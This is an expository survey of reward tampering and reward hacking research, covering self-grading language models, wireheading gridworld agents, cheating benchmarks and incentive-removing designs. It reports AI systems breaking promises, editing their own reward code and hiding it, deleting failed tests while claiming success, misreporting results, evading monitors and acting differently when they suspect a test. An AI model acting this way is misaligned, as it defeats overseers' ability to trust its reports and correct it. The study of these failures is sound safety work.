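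In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one favouring honesty and the other completion of the task. The model broke its promise this often:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
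|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Early in training, believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubles the model's odds of breaking a promise; late in training, it multiplies them by about 68. Because the leadership always wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, the late model can't simply have been using the grader as a guide to its developer's wishes.

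This counts against any confident claim that reward training leaves models indifferent to reward. It is also what we would expect from Turner's mechanism in a model that already thinks about graders, because reward strengthens the thinking that came before it. In one case, the late model was asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also included a stray block of text showing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model worked out what the grader rewarded and answered 4.

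The result is narrower than Cohen's conclusion. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. A model that wants its grader's approval may also have no interest in the number the grader sends, so it may write whatever the grader likes without trying to tamper with that number. The tests mainly cover coding, where reward training is heavy and the signs of grading are easy to see.

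Training gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model, to hack its reward raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. A second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, moved much less. In a companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can also hack from a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward at all. A high rate of hacking is therefore weak evidence of a model's goals.

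Some of the evidence comes from the models' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading this activity in Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which shows that the representation was helping it to earn reward.

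Redwood Research proposes "honest tests" to find out whether a model would set its own reward if it could. Developers would give a model real control over its weights and training process inside a sealed container, tell it so truthfully, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode should do so, even if it expects the developers to scrap it afterwards. But the model may not believe what it is told, and training it on the results may teach it to believe such claims even less.

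## What trained agents do when they can reach their own reward

An ideal agent that can give itself the maximum reward at any step will always do so if honest work earns less. Trained agents may not, because they may never find the exploit or may pursue something other than reward. They may also tamper even when honest work would earn more. Researchers have tested these possibilities by giving small simulated agents and language models a way to reach their own reward.

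### Models that grade themselves

Tampering should be easiest for a language model whose reward is the grade it gives itself, because it can give a high grade at any time without preparation. Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news story in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. After every round, a policy-gradient algorithm made the model's output more probable if the reward was above a running average and less probable if it was below.

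They compared three conditions:

- Control: the model only answers, and its reward is the true score of the answer.
- Honest: the model also grades its answer between 0 and 1, but its reward is still the true score.
- Self-grade: the model grades its answer, and the grade is its reward.

The honest and self-grade models received the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward.

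When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95, but accuracy stayed near 0.05. Accuracy was measured with ROUGE, which scores how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

A model can learn to give itself high grades without knowing what a reward is. The training algorithm uses the grade as the reward for both the answer and the grade itself. If the model gives a poor summary a high grade of 1, the update makes both the poor summary and the 1 more probable. High grades therefore become more common, but nothing improves the summaries.

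Grade inflation (the average grade minus the average accuracy) reached about 0.92 for summaries in the self-grade condition. It was about 0.55 in the honest condition, where a high grade earned no reward. Ordinary overconfidence therefore accounted for more than half of the inflation, and control over the reward added the remaining 0.37 or so.

For film reviews, self-grading models inflated their grades by only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that a model expects a lower grade for honest work on an ambiguous task such as summarising, which makes a guaranteed 1 more attractive. But the maximum grade of 1 could produce the same pattern, because a model that classifies 80 per cent of reviews correctly can't inflate its average grade by more than 0.20.

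Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75 per cent of the sums right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may use both tampering and honest work as sources of reward. A simpler possible explanation is that once nearly every grade is 1, the reward is almost constant, so training no longer pushes the model's arithmetic in any direction. A model that could already add would then keep adding, like the robot that kept cleaning out of habit after its reward program got stuck.

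The experiment shows that models, at least small ones, quickly learn an easy exploit during training, but it doesn't show whether they would search for a difficult one. Africa and Ting warn that cutting the link between grade and reward may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because its grades could still influence whether developers deploy it.

### An exploit that is hardly worth using

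Some designers hope to make exploits harmless by limiting how much reward an agent can get from them. Metoyer tested this with a *homeostatic* reward, which an agent receives for satisfying its needs, much as a person feels relief when hunger eases. The total reward can therefore never exceed the amount available for satisfying the needs the agent started with.

The agent moves around a small grid and sees only a patch of 7 × 7 squares. In a task called DoorKey, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal within 640 steps. It earns up to 1 point for succeeding, and less the longer it takes. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball.

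The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount at every step. A new view lowers the need for novelty by 0.1, while picking something up or opening a door brings the corresponding need down to 0. The *drive*, D, is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and the agent's extra reward at step t is the amount by which the drive falls:

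r_t = D_t − D_{t+1}

The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Without discounting, the rewards telescope to 0.75 minus the drive at the end, and since the drive is never negative, the total can't exceed 0.75. With discounting, the total over T steps is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + ⋯ + γᵀ⁻²D_{T−1}) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T.

Every term after D₀ lowers the total or leaves it unchanged, so the cap is still 0.75 for every policy, whatever the agent does to its needs.

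Metoyer then let the agent tamper by changing one of its seven actions, which normally does nothing in these tasks, to reset all three needs to 0. Taking this action at the start collects the whole 0.75 at once. The reward program is unchanged, but the needs it reads no longer depend on what the agent has done in the grid.

An agent that never solves the task can therefore earn at most 0.75 in total. Solving it adds the task reward, but the needs keep growing on the way to the goal, so Metoyer checked whether solving the task earns more. For each task, Metoyer took 200 layouts, found the shortest solution to each by computer search, and added a few variants, such as pressing the reset before setting off. In the settings where agents trained with the reset, the best solution to each layout earned at least 1.46, nearly twice the maximum without solving the task, and used the reset once or twice.

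The margin was narrowest in a setting without the reset, where needs grew by 1/20 a step. There, the shortest route returned no more than the cap on 35 of the 200 DoorKey layouts. But if the agent also dropped the key and picked it up again to relieve its need once more, its route returned at least 0.97 on all of them. An ideal agent would therefore solve the task in every layout Metoyer checked, with or without the reset.

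The trained agents did not. Metoyer trained each agent for two million steps with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. PPO can rescale its estimates of how much better or worse than expected each action turned out, and Metoyer tried it with and without this rescaling. A run counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes towards the end of training.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Rescaling | Runs solved without the reset | Runs solved with the reset |
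|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey as a whole, 71 of 80 runs solved the task without the reset and 2 of 80 with it.

Metoyer calls this wireheading, though the agents spent most of their steps on other actions. An agent that chose its actions at random would press the reset on 14 per cent of steps. When needs grew slowly in DoorKey, the trained agents pressed it on 6 per cent of steps with rescaling and 10 per cent without. When needs grew quickly, they pressed it on 27 per cent with rescaling and 19 per cent without. Their choice of actions stayed close to random throughout. They picked up the key in most episodes, opened the door in only about one in six, and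 wandered until time was nearly up. They still collected between 93 and 96 per cent of the cap.

Even a random agent gets nearly all the reward available from tampering, which may explain why the agents fail at the task. A random agent takes six other steps on average before it first presses the reset, and with γ = 0.99 this delay reduces the 0.75 on offer by about 6 per cent. An agent can therefore gain only slightly more from its needs, by timing its presses better. Metoyer suggests that the frequent small rewards for pressing then drown out the rare large one for reaching the goal. This is still a hypothesis, but a failure to find the goal can't explain the result, because all but one of the 80 DoorKey runs reached it at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps.

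Charging for the reset restored the task. Metoyer tested this in DoorKey with slowly growing needs and rescaling on:

| Price per press | Runs solved | Share of steps on the reset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

In a simplified version of the grid, an ideal agent gains only about 0.011 from having the reset, so it stops using it once the penalty for doing so exceeds that amount. An exploit worth about a hundredth of a point was therefore enough to stop nearly every trained agent from earning a task reward of almost a whole point. With the reset available, agents given the homeostatic reward also did worse than agents given the task reward alone. In the same DoorKey experiment, agents solved the task in 11 of 20 runs with the task reward alone, in all 20 with both rewards but no reset, and in only one with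 both rewards and the reset.

Everitt and colleagues' diagrams can show that an ideal agent has no incentive to tamper, but proving that honest work earns more reward does not show that a given algorithm will learn to do it. Metoyer's agents never took up the task, even though they had no incentive to avoid it.

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of experiments, and 9 of 23 hypotheses failed. With a penalty of 0.1, Metoyer expected 17 of 20 agents to keep tampering and only 3 to solve the task. Instead, 7 kept tampering and all 20 solved it. Metoyer also expected many of the failed runs to have partly learned the task before the reset drew them away. Only 7 of the 77 runs that reached the goal and later failed had partly learned it, so "captured" is a slightly misleading word for the rest.

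Other failed predictions concerned agents without the reset. In DoorKey, when needs grew by 1/20 a step, 9 or 10 of 10 runs, depending on how one counts, ended with the agent repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. This is reward gaming, and it didn't produce a good return either. It kept one need low while the other two grew almost to their maximum, and these agents' average return was −0.94. Metoyer thought the agents fell into the habit before they ever found the goal, and so expected that starting them in the goal room would prevent it. It made no difference (10 of 20 runs, against 9 of 20). The habit also didn't last in KeyCorridor, where Metoyer had expected it in 12 of 20 runs at the fastest growth rate and found it in none.

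These results come from two small grid tasks and one learning algorithm, PPO, with nearly the same settings throughout. Metoyer never varied the PPO setting that encourages random behaviour. Since the failed agents behaved almost randomly, a different value might change the result a good deal.

### From small cheats to larger ones

The agents in both of these studies could practise the exploit throughout their training. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model would tamper with its reward after practising only milder forms of cheating, in an experiment the company summarises in *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating. At first, it could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. Later, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. Finally, the researchers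 tested it in a setting where they had never trained it, giving it access to a copy of its own training code, including the part that computed its reward.

The model edited its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of these, it also altered a file to hide what it had done. A model that had only been trained to be helpful made no attempts in 100,000 trials. A true rate above 3 in 100,000 would probably have produced at least one, so the cheating tasks made tampering at least 40 times as common.

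The researchers then tried to remove the tendency. Training the model to be harmless as well as helpful made no significant difference. Training it not to flatter users reduced tampering substantially, but it still tampered more than a model that had not been trained on the cheating tasks.

The model almost never tampered, even though the researchers made tampering easy to consider by telling it that it was in training, giving it a private space to plan in, and deliberately building tasks that rewarded dishonesty. The few cases of tampering still show that a model can tamper without being rewarded for it. The exploration barrier is therefore weaker than it looks when each exploit is considered separately, because a model that has learned to cheat on a checklist already has some of the habits it needs to cheat on its reward.

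In November 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied this question using coding tasks from the company's actual training. They first trained a model on synthetic documents about how such tasks could be exploited, then trained it on the tasks in the usual way, and it learned to cheat. Once it was cheating successfully in more than 2 per cent of episodes, its behaviour worsened on all six tests for other kinds of misconduct, compared with a run on the same tasks in which the researchers discouraged cheating. The researchers didn't need to set up a series of increasingly serious temptations this time, although the documents did give the model a head start.

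If cheating spreads like this, developers have a strong reason to stop models from learning it. But penalising the attempts that a monitor catches can set off the cycle of evasion that Baum described. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the model learn to cheat in a removable part of itself. When the monitor flags an attempt, the training algorithm changes only a separate set of added parameters, which the developers delete after training.

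Deleting the added parameters can also remove kinds of cheating that the monitor did not detect. One possible reason is that a policy-gradient update gets smaller as the rewarded action becomes more probable, so if the added parameters already make cheating likely, rewarding an undetected cheat changes the rest of the model less. The models still learned the intended tasks, but Hu and colleagues have tried the method only with small models and simple monitors.

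### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched on 1 December. Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, calculates how often an agent cheats in each, and averages the results. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds figures for several models to those on the tracker's home page:

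| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The rates in the table cover reward hacking in a broad sense. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan counts interfering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The scorer worked correctly, so this is gaming at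 most. Because the table includes such cases, a model's rate of tampering must be lower than its figure there, perhaps much lower.

An average can also hide cheating that is concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8 per cent. The table compares models from different companies, so it gives little information about whether cheating is declining over time.

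Tests from the summer of 2026 gave much higher rates. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most denied it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The same month, OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. InternetUA cites the break-in as a high-profile example of reward hacking.

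The security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and examined each of the 1,518 attempts. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that all but one of the models cheated when the instructions included no warning. They passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly, so 37 per cent of the passes came from cheating. Earlier audits of similar tests found cheating in 0.3 per cent of all attempts and in 3.4 per cent of successful ones.

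The strictest instructions against cheating, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the cheating shifted from looking up published solutions towards probing the testing system itself. Four models cheated more when told not to, but this finding needs caution because each model made only 23 attempts under each set of instructions, so one extra cheat raises a model's rate by more than four percentage points.

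All of these tests put a shortcut within reach, or at least use tasks where one is likely to exist, while ordinary work offers fewer shortcuts. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for Transluce, a research organisation. About 2 per cent contained a severe misrepresentation of success, and about 2 per cent a severe attempt to evade monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to update, then said it had converted all the tests. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, an older set of tests with tools and natural-looking shortcuts, found similarly modest rates of reward hacking, from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for the worst of 13 models.

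How often a model cheats varies between tests. Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs in Gray Swan's scenarios, but in about 30 per cent of runs in a benchmark still under development at Goodhart Labs.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10 per cent of runs on the Goodhart Labs benchmark, and nearly all of the cheating occurred in two environments. In one environment with a deliberately planted shortcut, it cheated 34 per cent of the time. That rate fell to 7 per cent when peralice added a line to the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line had hardly any effect on the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57 per cent of the time without it and 53 per cent with it.

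We would expect this drop from a model that adjusts to its grader, like the late o3 model that kept its promises when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. It seems to fit less well as a case of a model following clearer instructions, as Astra did when it gave up the chess engine in Hoang's games. Hoang had defined what kind of chess playing was wanted, whereas the model learns from peralice's line only that someone is measuring its behaviour, not how to do the task. If Fable 5.2 recognises Gray Swan's scenarios as tests without being told, its figure of 4.1 per cent is too low for work where it doesn't suspect a test.

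peralice calls these results very tentative, since they took only a couple of days and the comparison rests on a single environment. The closer look at Fable's answers is still instructive. At first, some runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating looked like the grader's mistakes, because Fable's descriptions of its solutions were innocent. On inspection, the descriptions were false. Fable had reported slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the differences mattered. Any test that relies on a model's own account of its work would have missed this.

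Almost all of these tests study one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents worked in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions. The experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. The rate was 94 per cent among agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and been accepted. The effect carried over to new problems with an empty record, where 70 per cent of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not seen one.

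When Vaid changed only the label on a cheat from accepted to rejected, most agents still copied it. An agent that wants reward can learn from an accepted cheat what passes the check, but a rejected cheat should deter it. The copying therefore looks more like imitation than the pursuit of reward, and it may continue even if a developer fixes the scoring so that cheats earn nothing. Rejection by an AI reviewer worked better, but 34 per cent of agents still cheated afterwards. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others, so a model that seems honest when tested alone may cheat often among other agents.

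## Agents designed to have no reason to tamper

Monitors, penalties and warnings often leave an agent with something to gain from tampering, so they work only until the agent finds a way past them. A designer could lock the reward program away or encrypt it, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most such defences. They look instead for objectives that give the agent nothing to gain from tampering, even if it succeeds. In their diagrams, this means removing the path from action to reward that runs through the reward function.

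### Judging the future by today's reward function

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered the problem while designing Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that sets their goal. His solution was to have such a program evaluate every future it considers using its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimisation*.

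At step k, a standard agent maximises the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + ⋯

This sum scores each future state by the setting that will be in force when the agent gets there. The redesigned agent maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + ⋯

The sum uses Θₖ, which the agent can no longer change when it chooses its action. The agent can still alter Θₖ₊₁, but that setting no longer appears in the sum.

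For the cleaning robot, this removes the whole gain from writing 100 into its own score. That plan used to return 810, but it returns 0 when scored by today's program, because the three patches of dirt stay on the floor. Putting the cloth over the camera and spilling dirt still return 15.79 and 6.16 under the new objective, because those plans don't change the program.

An agent of this kind may undo its own work. If its reward function changes from rewarding rocks to rewarding diamonds, it will first push rocks into the goal area and later clear them out. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency, and distinguish two ways an agent can plan when its reward function may change. A *TI-considering* agent predicts that its later actions will serve whatever reward function it has by then. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it would always serve its current reward function, although it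 will switch when the function changes.

The two behave very differently in the rocks-and-diamonds grid, where the initial settings wrongly reward rocks and a visit to the user corrects them. Under the initial settings, ten steps with a rock in the goal area are worth 10, and ten steps with a diamond there are worth −10. The TI-considering agent foresees that visiting the user would make it collect diamonds instead, so it has a strong reason to keep its current reward function and no reason to improve it. It therefore avoids the user and the parameter tiles and gathers rocks.

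The TI-ignoring agent expects to gather rocks whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to make a detour. The user's tile lies directly below its starting position and a wall blocks the way to the right, so the agent walks over that tile, receives the correction and gathers diamonds as intended. It does not seek the correction, so it would have kept gathering rocks if the user had stood in a far corner.

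This indifference also means that a TI-ignoring agent won't protect a good reward function from accidents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a related 2016 result by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter: agents that judge the future by their current utility function are safe from harmful self-modification, but "ignorant" agents, which overlook the effects of self-modification, may modify themselves because they are indifferent to it. Everitt and colleagues therefore leave the choice between the two designs to the designer, who must decide whether protecting the function matters more than being able to change it.

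Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring because it estimates the value of a state from the best action available there, even if the agent will later do something else. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may be TI-considering.

The guarantees rest on three assumptions, each of which can fail:

- The reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read it, the agent may rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.
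- It is *uninformative* about what the world will do next. If the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, a TI-considering agent may change the function to provoke the reaction. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't need this assumption.
- It is *state-based*, meaning that today's function scores future states without regard to the reward function in force at the time. Suppose an owner who wants up-to-date software adds a point for every step on which the reward program carries the newest version number. Today's function then rewards a change to tomorrow's, and the robot has a reason to forge the number.

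*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) makes current-reward optimisation practical for Q-learning-style agents and applies it to other kinds of reward hacking as well as tampering. The method reached optimal returns in its test settings. ORPO-style methods, which keep a policy close to a trusted one, often could not both avoid hacking and learn the best policy.

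### Learning a goal without choosing it

A TI-ignoring agent accepts correction because it does not plan for it. If its owner corrects it often, the agent may waste effort, such as by spending the morning on work it has to undo in the afternoon. An agent that expects corrections could prepare for them, but it might also try to influence them.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate the danger with a child who asks a parent what career to pursue and treats the first answer as final. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor brings 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it will ask the mother. It learns nothing from her answer and has in effect chosen its own goal. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*, because the agent's actions can change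 which reward function it should expect to end up with. If the child loses a point by asking the mother, it still asks her and gets 9 instead of 1, even though losing that point makes it worse off under both reward functions.

They then trained a Q-learning agent on a small grid, with money one step up, a stethoscope one step down, and a parent on either side. Each move reduced the return by 0.1, and the mother's answer counted as the right one. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent learned never to ask. Until it asked, the learning process treated the two careers as equally likely, so the money was worth 5 instead of 10. By the learning process's estimate, the agent earned 4.9, but its true return was −0.1. Going straight to the stethoscope would have earned it 0.9.

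In another version, the agent already knew that the mother would say "banker" but still walked over to hear her say it, because only a spoken answer counted. As a result, it got 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it could have had.

An agent can have a reason to tamper with its goal even if its actions can't change the probability of each possible goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. The goal is equally likely to be a white win or a black win, with or without the swap. But the agent will choose the swap, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

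Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter property. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't change, so its actions can only reveal those facts. If the parents are certain to agree, for example, the child gets the same answer whichever one it asks, and by asking it only learns which world it lives in.

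In *direct learning*, the agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θ\*), where Θ\* is the intended setting, and treats whatever the user says or does as evidence about Θ\*. No action can change Θ\*, so the agent cannot increase this sum by tampering with its reward function. Under assumptions like the three above, Everitt and colleagues show that the agent's only possible reason to influence the user's data is to make them more informative. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user first and then gathers diamonds.

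The weak point is how the agent interprets the evidence. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how the user's words relate to that reward, and the designer has to specify the relation in advance. Suppose the designer assumes that an owner who wants diamonds says "diamonds" nine times out of ten, and one who wants rocks says it one time in ten. If the robot starts from even odds, hearing "diamonds" once makes it 90 per cent sure that the owner wants diamonds, and hearing it three times brings the odds to 729 to 1. If the designer instead assumes that the owner answers at random, the robot will ignore every correction.

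The common assumption that the user acts more or less rationally towards the intended goal doesn't hold for corrupted data. Suppose the owner answers by pressing a button, and the robot's model attributes every press to the owner. A book that falls on the button three times will then convince the robot as much as three presses by the owner. The robot has no reason to drop the book itself, because its model doesn't predict that this would produce an answer, but it also can't recognise that the owner didn't make those presses.

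The *counterfactual reward function* avoids specifying that relation. The agent maximises the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward written in the envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. If it refers to what someone would have written if they had never turned the agent on, the agent can still write a note, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the other note would have said.

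In the gridworld, the harmless policy could be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user corrects the settings can work out that following this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. The agent relies on an accurate model of cause and effect instead of a theory of what the user means. It may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

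Both designs leave the agent with a reason to get more information. Designers often want this, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user. Even if the agent cannot bias the user's answer, it could still extract it sooner than the user would like.

Making a learning process unriggable also reduces flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so the designer has to settle a great deal beforehand. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which the agent's learning is uninfluenceable but the agent is TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process itself. If the learning goes wrong, the owner can replace the process with a rule that just outputs the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to resist.

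### Making false inputs worthless

These designs protect the reward function but not the information it receives. One answer is a *history-based* reward function, which rewards only the right sequence of actions. Such a function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, but a designer who could write it could usually program the policy directly, without reinforcement learning.

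*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes a more useful answer, in which the agent first learns a model of the world and its utility then depends on the state of the world according to that model. If the cleaning robot hangs a cloth over its camera, it knows it has done so and still believes there are three patches of dirt on the floor, so covering the camera does not increase its utility. Everitt and colleagues call this a *belief-based* reward.

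Hibbard's example is a world with three switches, two of which the agent can observe. The agent gets a point whenever it correctly guesses the position of the third. The switches follow a fixed cycle, except that at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that one of them does the opposite of what the cycle requires. The agent can also use a delusion box to set its two observations to any values.

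False observations earn no points because they don't change the third switch. They also hide the real observations, and after 69 steps without those, there is an even chance that at least one irregular move has made the agent's predictions wrong. Its expected score is therefore higher if it leaves the box alone. Hibbard notes that this depends on the world being unpredictable. In a deterministic world that the agent has already learned, it would lose nothing by blocking its real observations.

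The agent has to learn its model, so nobody knows in advance which part of the model will represent the third switch. The designer can only supply a description, such as "the variable that the agent does not observe", and rely on the agent to find a part that fits. This is easy with three switches, but Hibbard's more realistic example is a utility function that depends on whether John Smith is healthy, which requires the agent to find both the man and his health in its learned model.

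Everitt and colleagues show that a reward program that reads an agent's beliefs can fail when the agent's model is retrained. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A program that reads only the numbers would then reward the opposite behaviour, even though the floor had not changed. A TI-considering agent would have a reason to prevent retraining, unlike a TI-ignoring one. Even with a stable model, the agent might reach beliefs that the program misinterprets, so the design works only if the program can interpret the agent's beliefs accurately.

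The beliefs must also contain the relevant facts. A model trained to predict observations will track the real diamonds only if they might affect what the agent observes later. They do in the second gridworld, because a fifth fake clears the view and the real diamonds reappear. If the fakes were permanent, the model could stop tracking the real diamonds without making worse predictions.

Hibbard argues that an agent with a bad model has more serious problems than wireheading, since it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer. That is fair for gross errors, but an agent can predict the world very well with a model that nobody else can read. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) has the same difficulty with a system meant to learn to care for others. The system's training measure depends on the actual state of the person receiving care, not on reports, which removes the incentive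 to falsify a report or hide an observation. The argument holds for a small finite model, but it is an open question whether a large model forms a suitable internal description of that person.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, accept that an agent has no reason to fake success if its utility is based on the inner state of the world. But an agent that is still learning which utility function is right may fake its inputs to shift the evidence towards one that is easier to satisfy. Belief-based rewards therefore need to be combined with uninfluenceable learning.

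### When any reading may be false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies how much any agent could learn if it can't trust its reward signal. It models the problem as a *corrupt-reward MDP*, an ordinary MDP with an added corruption function that turns the true reward in each state into the observed one. In the paper's example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

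No agent does well without some limit on the possible corruption. For every world in which the shower reading is false, there is another in which it is true and the reading for baking cakes is false, and the two produce the same observations. The paper measures an agent by its *regret*, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows which world it is in. If every combination of true rewards and corruptions is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

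Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove that a standard agent can lose almost everything even if only a few states are corrupt and most states give a good reward. The same is true of an agent that aims at the true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence, so this design is not enough protection by itself. Such an agent will settle on whichever reading seems the best sign of a high true reward, and if that reading comes from a corrupt state, the agent has no way to find out.

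An ordinary agent learns about the reward in a state only by being there, so it can't check the shower's reading from anywhere else. With *decoupled* feedback, the agent can learn about one state while it is in another. Suppose there are two rooms, at most one of which gives false readings, and the agent can ask about both rooms from either. If it hears in both that the first room is worth 0 and the second 1, this can be false only if both rooms give false readings, which the assumption rules out. An ordinary agent hears only about the room it is in, so three of the four combinations of 0 and 1 remain possible.

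If at most q states are corrupt, an agent can learn a state's true reward by asking about it from more than 2q states, because a majority of the answers must be right. Asking from one state known to be safe, such as the laboratory where people built the robot, is also enough. Stories about what people value and careful human evaluations can meet these conditions. Inferring a person's goals from their actions may not, because the agent watches the person mostly from the state it is already in. This could be a problem for direct learning, which often relies on such evidence.

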